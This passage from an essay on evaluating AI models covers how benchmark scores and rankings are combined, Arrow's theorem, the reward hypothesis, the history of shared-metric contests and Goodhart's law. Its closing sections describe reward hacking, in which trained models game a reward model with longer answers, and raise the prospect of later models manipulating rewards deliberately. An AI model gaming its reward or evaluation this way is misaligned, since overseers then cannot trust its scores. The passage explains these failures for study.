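People who agree on all six scores can therefore still disagree about which model is best. More facts would help, such as how often an unsafe answer injures someone, but somebody would still have to decide how much injury a given amount of help can justify. No rule avoids this value judgment. Even ranking models by their lower score, which may look neutral, places a model that scores 51 on both qualities above A, giving up 39 points of helpfulness for one point of safety. It also assumes that 68 for helpfulness is as good as 68 for safety. A weighted average doesn't need that assumption, but it does need equal intervals on each scale, which benchmark scores may not have.

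### Combining rankings

An evaluator who distrusts the units can discard the scores and combine rankings. Each benchmark then resembles a voter, and each model resembles a candidate. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows:

- Benchmark 1: A, B, C
- Benchmark 2: B, C, A
- Benchmark 3: C, A, B

Three models can be ranked on three benchmarks so that A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Majority voting across the benchmarks then produces a cycle with no best model, even though each benchmark's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

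It also occurs with real models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this case among the HELM results for MMLU's questions on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The team searched through combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Rankings also ignore the size of each difference, so GPT-3.5's advantage over GPT-4 in length, a fraction of a byte, counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

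Averaging each model's ranks always produces an overall order, but adding a new model can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose A comes first and B second on three benchmarks, and B comes first and A second on two others. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. A new model, D, then comes last on the first three benchmarks and between B and A on the other two. B's average is still 1.6, but A's rises to 1.8, so B now leads even though neither model's scores have changed.

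Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models ranked on accuracy, time and length. The team then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall.

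### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better way of combining rankings would avoid all such problems. For benchmarks, his conditions are roughly these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering.** The result is a consistent ranking of all the models, without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
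- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B, and not on where other models come.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single benchmark always decides the overall order.

With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting violates the ordering condition, and average ranks violate independence. Ranking by one benchmark alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. According to *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on the algorithms that train models, benchmarking schemes usually aim for a single overall order anyway.

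The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it does not cover an average of scores. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a definite number of points on another, and evaluators turned to rankings to avoid that assumption.

Gordienko and colleagues try to solve the problem by relaxing the first condition. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and some patterns of rankings rule out cycles in majority voting. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, on either side, from its top-ranked model. For MMLU's questions on human ageing, accuracy ranks two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 as B, A, C, time ranks them C, A, B, and length ranks them A, C, B. Each metric has a different winner, but all three rankings fit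 the line B–A–C, and majority voting ranks the models A, C, B.

The team tested many combinations of models and metrics on each MMLU subject. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. Much of this consistency comes from combining metrics that measure nearly the same thing, which is when combining them is least needed. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly they match an answer to the key. With three accuracy metrics, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so in 80.84% of cases.

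A buyer may also still be able to choose a model, or at least narrow the choice, when there is a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other and, if none does, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had an outright winner. The method produced a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

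### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024) looked for a similar problem in these benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and how easily a benchmark's overall ranking changes.

To calculate diversity, they add up each model's ranks across all tasks. If the tasks agree, the totals are far apart, and if they disagree, the totals are close together. With n tasks and m models, diversity is

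W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. If all the tasks give the same ranking, W is 0. In the cycle of A, B and C above, every model has a total of 6, so Σ is 0 and W is 1.

To measure sensitivity, Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. They then search for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changes the overall ranking the most.

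| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap places | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the table |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the table |

Across the benchmarks that use averages, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swap and at 0.77 with the largest move. For eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models to a list of the best ones and found corresponding correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. In over half of these benchmarks, one of the leading models could move by at least half the length of the list.

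The figures for averages are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers. When the search had to leave at least half of the answers intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs still swapped order, and one model's rank shifted by 45% of the table's length.

Noise is also probably not an irrelevant change. Shrinking the gaps on one task has the same effect on the average as giving that task less weight, so Zhang and Hardt are in effect measuring how much the ranking depends on the weights. The trade-off is then almost inevitable, because no positive weights can alter the ranking if every task gives the same one, and the more the tasks disagree, the more the weights matter. A benchmark that covers many different qualities therefore depends heavily on its makers' choice of weights, even when they choose an unweighted average.

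### When preferences fit on one scale

A weighted average is only one way to combine several qualities in one number. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a number of any kind can represent a person's preferences. They used four axioms about choices that include gambles, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another.

1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
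2. **Transitivity.** Someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. **Independence.** Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other odds.
4. **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, so utility is an interval scale. But it measures how much the person wants an outcome, not how capable a model is.

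A buyer can satisfy all four axioms with a utility function equal to the lower of a model's two scores, and that buyer will choose B. The theorem therefore gives no special support to weighted averages. Weighted averages never select B, which is a good objection to using them but not to using a single number.

Lexical priorities are harder to represent. Suppose a buyer always prefers the option with the higher expected safety score and uses helpfulness only to break ties. If X scores 90 on both qualities, Y scores 50 on helpfulness and 90 on safety, and Z scores 50 on both, the buyer prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But a gamble between X and Z with any chance of Z, however small, has an expected safety score below 90, so the buyer prefers Y to the gamble. With no chance of Z, the buyer gets X and prefers it to Y. No probability therefore makes the gamble exactly as good as Y, which violates continuity.

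Without gambles, a single number can sometimes reproduce lexical priorities. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 101 × safety + helpfulness gives the right order, because no gain in helpfulness can make up for the loss of one safety point. With gambles, the same formula lets a big enough gain in helpfulness make up for a tiny chance of losing that point. Many people would consider this an improvement. Someone with a true lexical priority for safety would give up any amount of helpfulness to avoid the slightest extra risk, and would probably end up with a model that refuses everything.

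A minimum standard can violate independence. Suppose a company wants average safety across its products to be at least 65 and, subject to that, as much helpfulness as possible. It prefers B to A because A's safety score is only 50. Then suppose that half of its customers will use C anyway. Combining C with B gives averages of 59 for helpfulness and 79 for safety, and combining C with A gives 70 for both. Both combinations meet the standard, but the one with A is more helpful, so the company now prefers A. This reversal looks sensible, which suggests that violating an axiom isn't always a mistake.

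### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of such a reward. In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further, arguing in "Reward is Enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

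In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't select some of the best compromises (model B is an example), and that a number can't represent lexical priorities. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective, so that it could learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly if its users' priorities changed. An agent that had seen only the combined number would have little information to adapt with. They also point to animals, which have distinct systems for hunger, thirst and pain.

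Silver and colleagues defend the single reward partly on the grounds that a solution to a general problem also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the version with many rewards is more general, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They are right, but this doesn't show that the extra generality is necessary. An agent still has to choose between actions, and it may do so by combining its separate rewards into one number with a rule such as taking the lowest.

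Combining several qualities in one number is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent adds up rewards from many steps. Suppose an assistant will answer two questions and its designer wants one full answer and one cautious answer, in either order. The second answer should then earn more if it is the kind the assistant hasn't given yet. No pair of numbers for full and cautious answers can achieve this if the reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with rewards of this type, called Markov rewards. It also gives efficient methods for checking whether a task can be expressed and, if it can, constructing the reward.

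Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories of what an agent observes and does. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which the team calls temporal γ-indifference. If t is a first step and h is everything after it, the fifth axiom requires that

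u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on what follows. The first step may therefore reduce the difference in value between two later histories, but it can't reverse their order. The designer who wants one answer of each type violates this axiom, because the best second answer depends on the first. Letting the agent's record of its situation include its earlier answer solves the problem.

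This result doesn't settle whether all goals should satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that the usual objections to the reward hypothesis amount to rejecting particular axioms. They also note that Melvin Hausner extended the utility theorem to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more critical of completeness. A designer who writes a reward function has to compare every pair of outcomes, even if the choice is between justice and happiness, and some philosophers deny that people can always make such comparisons.

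### The case against a common unit

Otto Neurath, a socialist economist, belonged to the Vienna Circle and was therefore a positivist in the strict sense. He rejected measuring welfare in an abstract, universal unit, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Otto Neurath*, he thought welfare was made up of several factors that could not be reduced to one.

In *Personal Life and Class Struggle* (1928), Neurath considered whether a society should save coal by making people work harder. The answer depends partly on technical questions, such as how soon water or solar power might replace coal. It also depends on how much the society cares about later generations, who might freeze if coal runs out. Neurath saw no unit that could measure both the extra labour and the future cold. He wanted planners to describe the housing, food, health and working hours under each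 alternative and let people choose.

The economist Ludwig von Mises had already argued in 1920, against Neurath's earlier proposals, that nobody could run a modern economy without money. A factory can combine materials, machines and labour in countless ways, and without prices its managers couldn't tell which combination wastes the least. But Mises didn't think that money measures everything. He thought people should consider a waterfall's beauty before building a hydroelectric plant that might spoil it, even though that beauty doesn't appear in the accounts. In *Commensurability and beyond*, Greenwood (2006) also reads Mises as allowing for values that money can't measure. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, since Mises needed a common unit for comparing methods of production, while Neurath denied that one exists for human welfare as a whole.

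Neurath also complicates the claim that positivism is to blame for single metrics, because he was a logical empiricist whose economics insisted on describing welfare richly. O'Neill and Uebel (2008), in *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory?*, describe a similar assumption in welfare economics, where several writers have thought that a richer account of welfare requires removing logical empiricism's influence.

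*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the small-improvement argument to question the common assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. Suppose someone compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving and finds neither better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the accountant would make accounting better. But the person may still find neither better even with the higher salary, in which case the careers weren't equally good to begin with.

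The argument also applies to models A and C. A buyer may be unable to say that either is better, and may still be unable to after A's helpfulness rises from 90 to 91. No single number can represent both judgments. If A and C had the same number, the improved A would have a higher one and would have to rank above C.

A buyer often doesn't know which AI model is better, because nobody knows exactly how much harm a safety score of 50 will lead to, and one extra point isn't enough to overcome the doubt. Chang thinks ignorance can't explain every case in which a small improvement fails to settle a comparison. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea knows how both taste, and may still find neither better, even if the coffee improves slightly.

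Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. To show that very different things can be compared, she imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that starts with a terrible painter who is plainly less creative than Mozart and ends with Michelangelo. She argues that one small step in this series can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the ancient paradox in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, and I find it less convincing than the small-improvement argument. An evaluator doesn't need to choose between Raz and Chang, because a single number can't represent incomparability or parity.

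Sociologists study how people come to use common units. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and treat it as a form of power. Espeland had studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded Yavapai land. Many residents refused to discuss a price. They thought that anyone who compared the land with money at all misunderstood it, so a better estimate would not have answered their objection. Calling something incommensurable can be a political claim about how people should treat it.

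### Whether every choice implies a trade-off

Defenders of single metrics can fairly reply that people have to choose anyway. A hospital that buys A instead of C has accepted 40 fewer points of safety for 40 more points of helpfulness, whether or not it wrote down any weights, and refusing to state that trade-off only hides it. Chang would agree with part of this, since she argues in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) that a justified choice always depends on how the alternatives compare in the respects that matter.

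But the hospital's choice does not establish a common unit for helpfulness and safety. If the hospital uses a weighted average, buying A instead of C shows only that helpfulness has at least half the weight. If it chooses B, no weights can explain the decision. Choosing B over A gives up 22 points of helpfulness for 18 of safety, which requires more weight on safety. Choosing B over C gives up 22 points of safety for 18 of helpfulness, which requires more weight on helpfulness. The rate at which the hospital trades one quality for the other therefore depends on how much of each it already has.

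A defender could answer that a hospital would still have a utility function, even if a complicated one, provided its choices were consistent enough to satisfy the axioms. That is true, and there is an argument that its choices should satisfy them. Suppose the hospital finds neither A nor C better, and neither C nor the improved version of A better. It might exchange the improved A for C, and later exchange C for the original A, ending up with a plainly worse model than it started with. A complete set of preferences would prevent this, but so would remembering the first exchange and refusing anything worse than the model it gave up. The argument therefore doesn't prove that the hospital needs a single number.

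The reply also works better for some uses of a metric than for others. A company that trains one model for everyone can't leave the trade-off between helpfulness and safety to its customers, and if it states the weights it used, people who bear the risks can object to them. A leaderboard's makers don't have to choose a model for anyone, but if they combine the two qualities into a single ranking, they apply the same trade-off to a hospital and a novelist, who may have good reasons to want different ones.

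## What competition on a shared metric achieves

Many of the contests that shaped machine learning had one task and one metric, so nobody had to decide how to weigh one quality against another. Speech recognition contests scored systems on how many words they got right, and image classification contests on how many photographs they labelled correctly. The case for a single metric rests largely on how well these contests worked, after three decades in which AI researchers couldn't agree on what counted as progress.

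### The Common Task Framework

The linguist Mark Liberman calls this kind of contest the Common Task Framework. *50 years of data science*, an essay by the statistician David Donoho based on a 2015 talk, describes how it works. Competitors use a public set of training data, which includes the right answers, to build a rule for predicting such answers. A referee then runs each rule on test data that no competitor has seen, and software reports the accuracy.

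An early example is the speech recognition test that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran in June 1988 for the laboratories it funded. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes how the test worked.

1. **Shared data.** Every laboratory used the same collection of recorded sentences, with a vocabulary of 991 words. For systems meant to understand any voice, researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test.
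2. **A hidden test.** The National Bureau of Standards picked 300 sentences that earlier tests hadn't used, 25 from each of 12 speakers. It held back other recordings for later years.
3. **Automatic scoring.** A program lined up each system's transcript with the correct one and counted the words that the system had replaced, dropped or added. The Bureau also had to standardise spelling, because one laboratory's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the answer key had one.
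4. **A comparison.** The laboratories reported their results to one another. Public leaderboards came later.

The first round, in March 1987, shows why systems must be tested on the same data to be compared. The company BBN tested a system trained on its test speakers' voices, using 100 sentences from four people. Carnegie Mellon University tested a system without that training on a different 100 sentences from ten people. The tests for the two kinds of system had 100 sentences in common in October 1987 and were identical in June 1988.

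Researchers could also find faults in the evaluation itself, because the procedure was written down and everyone used it. Pallett admits that the test sentences came from consecutive stretches of each recording session, although people tend to read carefully at the start and casually towards the end. The scoring program could also miscount a poor system's errors. In one simulation the system dropped 26.9% of the words, but the program reported 0.16%. Its estimate of the share of words recognised correctly was much better (19.4%, against a true 19.0%).

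### What DARPA replaced

Koch and Peterson (2024) use archives and 45 interviews to tell the history behind these tests in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. From the 1960s, DARPA gave a few leading AI researchers millions of dollars with few conditions, under the motto "Fund people, not projects!" The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy looked for it in formal logic and Marvin Minsky in the interaction of many simple modules, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The researchers demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles, but this seldom led to systems that could handle larger problems.

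DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge this work. According to a history the agency commissioned, they watched how nervous a speaker seemed and how other grant-holders reacted, because the grant-holders kept a "code of silence" about one another's failures. By the late 1980s, heavily advertised commercial systems had disappointed their buyers, and funding collapsed. Speech recognition had been distrusted for longer. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

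According to Koch and Peterson, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed the contests in 1985 so that the agency could see at once what it was getting for its money, and his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely different sounds and words are to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, against a larger field. The 1988 result is much better evidence because the recordings used in March 1987 were mismatched.

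Word accuracy is a crude measure, because it counts a misheard "the" as heavily as a misheard place name. But people who disagreed about the nature of language could all accept it, and comparing systems on it settled a question that years of argument had not. Similarly, in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten points below its rivals'. Its design was close to one from 1989, and its main innovation was training a far larger version on graphics cards, so reviewers looking for new theory might easily have passed it over.

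Koch and Peterson also argue that the contests eventually narrowed research to a single approach, which is part of the fourth claim about optimisation. Their history can't isolate the contests' contribution, because computers became faster and digital data more plentiful over the same decades, and statistical methods needed both.

### Data, code and a number to beat

Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that fields advance fastest when researchers share their data and code and compete on a defined challenge, all with so little effort that anyone can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes. Donoho calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility" and gives competition only part of the credit for the progress.

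Progress slows without shared data, shared code or a common challenge. In much clinical research, researchers can't share patients' data, so outsiders can't repeat their work. In the million-dollar Netflix contest to predict film ratings, teams did not have to share their code widely, which made it harder for others to build on their methods. Without code, nobody can tell whether a winner had a good idea or a lucky set of random adjustments. Without a challenge, researchers who share data and code have no common task, and few people have a reason to rerun their work. A score gives people a reason because it reduces a contribution to a number they can reproduce and then try to beat, so many small improvements can accumulate quickly.

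Donoho suggests that other methods would have improved as much as deep learning if they had received the same investment under the same arrangements. Koch and Peterson disagree, and think neural networks were unusually good at exploiting more data and computing power. The comparison between fields doesn't settle the matter, because problems whose answers are easy to check suit contests and may also be the ones on which progress comes quickly anyway.

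Protein structure prediction has had both advantages. Its regular contest, CASP, began about three decades ago, and AlphaFold's results there led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls this the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

### How many questions a test needs

A model's score on its own training examples is nearly worthless, since a program that had merely memorised them would get every one right. Researchers want to know the expected error,

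R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))],

where x is a new case, y is the right answer, f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can calculate this average, because nobody has all the cases the model might meet. But if the test questions are a random sample of those cases, and the developers didn't use them to build the model, the share of wrong answers on the test is an unbiased estimate of R. The argument needs no theory of how the model works, so rival schools can accept the result.

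The precision of the estimate depends on the number of questions. Suppose two models answer the same n questions. Let d be the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and let δ be the true difference in accuracy. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(d/n). Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they believe it, which requires

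n ≈ 4d / δ².

If d is a quarter, detecting a five-point gap takes 4 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 400 questions, and detecting a one-point gap takes 10,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. With 10,000 questions, the test would still miss a real one-point gap about half the time, and catching it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so it can barely separate models one point apart. On a benchmark with 500 questions, models have to be at least about 4.5 points apart to be separated.

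The calculation also assumes that nobody adapts to the test. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sets. The result will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other, because each score reveals a little about the answers and this information adds up. Statisticians therefore advised restricting access to test sets, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet and used them for years.

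### Rankings that survive a new test

To measure this damage, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles. According to Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* (2026), models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet images, but their order hardly changed. If the top models had ranked highly because of adaptation to the old test set, like the majority vote above, they should have lost most of their advantage on the new one. The similar losses across models suggest that the new images were harder.

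For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, full of noisy material from the web, and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also similar, which the matching order alone would not lead us to expect.

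Moritz Hardt uses these results to defend benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In a companion essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and reproduce social biases. He also accepts that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. But rankings do, and he concludes that they are what benchmarks contribute to science. If a network is 80% accurate on ImageNet, a researcher learns little about its accuracy on other datasets, but has good reason to expect it to beat a network that scored 70%.

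The evidence comes from image classification, and *ImageNot* compared landmark designs from different years. A new test is less likely to reverse large improvements than small gaps between models released in the same month.

### What changed with language models

Hardt thinks that large language models have removed some of the conditions that kept rankings stable. Models competing on ImageNet mostly trained on the same images. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and evaluators don't know how much of that text resembles the test. A model can therefore rank first because more of its training text resembled the test. Hardt proposes the train-before-test method as a remedy.

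Language models also do many tasks, so benchmark makers now combine many rankings or scores into one. This brings back the problems of voting.

The third change is that, as models overtake the people who grade them, evaluators have begun to use other models as judges. These judges are biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can partly correct for this by having people grade some of the many answers the judge has graded, then using the disagreements to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. A comparison that needs 10,000 human grades without a judge would still need at least 5,000 with one.

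### Numbers and distrust

DARPA's move from trusting researchers to scoring them fits a pattern the historian Theodore Porter described in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter argues that officials and professions adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders doubt their judgment. A rule that anyone can check protects an official against the charge of favouritism, even if an expert's judgment would have been better. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost–benefit analysis increasingly uniform because railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept challenging its plans for dams and waterways. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their elite education and secure position let them rely more openly on discretion.

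AI's leading researchers had been trusted, as the French engineers were, but they lost that trust in the 1980s. One of Liberman's colleagues complained that formal testing was "like being in first grade again", but the laboratories took part because money was scarce.

Porter's account weakens the charge of positivism, at least as an explanation of why people use single metrics. An agency can rely on word accuracy without believing that it captures the one true value of a speech system. It may want a procedure that doesn't depend on who knows whom, which also helps newcomers without famous teachers. But Porter's account doesn't show that the metric measures the right thing, since DARPA chose the tasks and even an impartial evaluator could only apply the rules it was given.

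### A compass and a certificate

Koyejo thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses of the same number in mind. A research team may use a score to judge which of two designs is better, while a hospital or regulator may treat it as proof that a system is fit for use. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), which Koyejo cites, practitioners of all kinds used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks adequate for following research, but people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantial decisions.

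The two uses differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A team that follows a misleading score usually wastes its own time and computing power. An unsafe system that passes a test and goes on sale harms people who had no say in the test. A company can also run a small trial before it commits, whereas a regulator often has to decide from public evidence. Developers will then tailor their systems to whatever threshold the regulator sets. Certificates of this kind exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo says nobody yet knows how to make a general one for AI systems with open-ended uses.

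Researchers also need evidence that a shared metric is a reliable guide. The ImageNet replications showed that one ranking of models held under one kind of change, but Koyejo warns that training aimed at the test can still send a whole field in the wrong direction.

This distinction answers the second of the objection's four claims, that people misread what kind of quantity a score is. A team choosing the better of two designs only needs to know which ranks higher, so the scores don't need equal intervals. The first claim still stands, because a ranking can be stable from test to test and still reflect something other than what the benchmark is named for. The third also stands when a benchmark combines several tasks. The fourth, in its strongest form, is that any number soon becomes useless when people compete to raise it. ImageNet is evidence against that, because its rankings held up through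 nearly a decade of intense competition.

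## What happens when a metric becomes the target

ImageNet kept ranking models reliably through years of competition, but other measures have broken down once people relied on them. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described an early case in 1975. Economists had found a stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money in the British economy, but it broke down when the Bank tried to use it to control the growth of the money supply. Goodhart's original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997, gave Goodhart's law its more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

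The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying how governments evaluate social programmes, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Goodhart's law covers only the fact that such scores stop being informative, while Campbell's law also covers the harm to teaching.

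### Four ways a metric can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind these failures. They imagine someone who wants a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so picks options with high values of M.

In the simplest case, which they call regressional, the metric equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + error.

High values of M then come partly from high quality and partly from luck. Suppose that models average 50 on a test, and that true quality and error have equal variance. A model that scores 70 has an expected quality of only 60. Any inexact metric has this problem, but it does little harm, because a model that scores 80 is still likely to be better than one that scores 70. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, suggests that this form is the easiest to correct, since an evaluator who knows the typical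 size of the errors can discount high scores accordingly.

The correction depends on how errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors that follow a bell curve produce only this weak effect. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest values of M. For example, if a few mediocre models were trained on a test's answers, most of the near-perfect scores may be theirs, and a buyer might do better with a model that scored 90.

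The extremal mechanism operates when optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, if 3% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a rise in score from 60% to 80% probably reflects better answers, but a model can get from 97% to 100% only by repeating the key's mistakes.

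In causal cases, someone changes the metric without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Developers often use a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a language model to get high scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

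The last mechanism, the adversarial one, requires another agent with different aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the closest to Campbell's law. Their example is a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. In AI, the other agent may be a company that wants a high rank, or the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to manipulate the reward on purpose, but warns that later ones might.

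### What the metric leaves out

A metric can also do damage when it measures one quality perfectly but leaves out another. Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide between making a model's answers accurate (x) and making them clear (y). The answers' true value to users is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either quality adds less than the one before. The team's benchmark measures only accuracy.

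| x (accuracy) | y (clarity) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The team starts by putting too much effort into clarity, so raising the benchmark score makes the answers more valuable at first. After x = 5, the score keeps rising but the value falls. Past x = 8, users are worse off than when the team began. Anyone who checked the benchmark against users' opinions early on would have concluded that it worked.

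In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a metric that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could still improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the metric, so it would not have finished optimising.

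That may not matter much if the omitted attributes are unimportant or can't fall far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the loss can exceed any limit. Let s be a list of the levels of all the attributes, U(s) its true value, and C(s) ≤ 0 the condition that the resources suffice. The theorem requires that, for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

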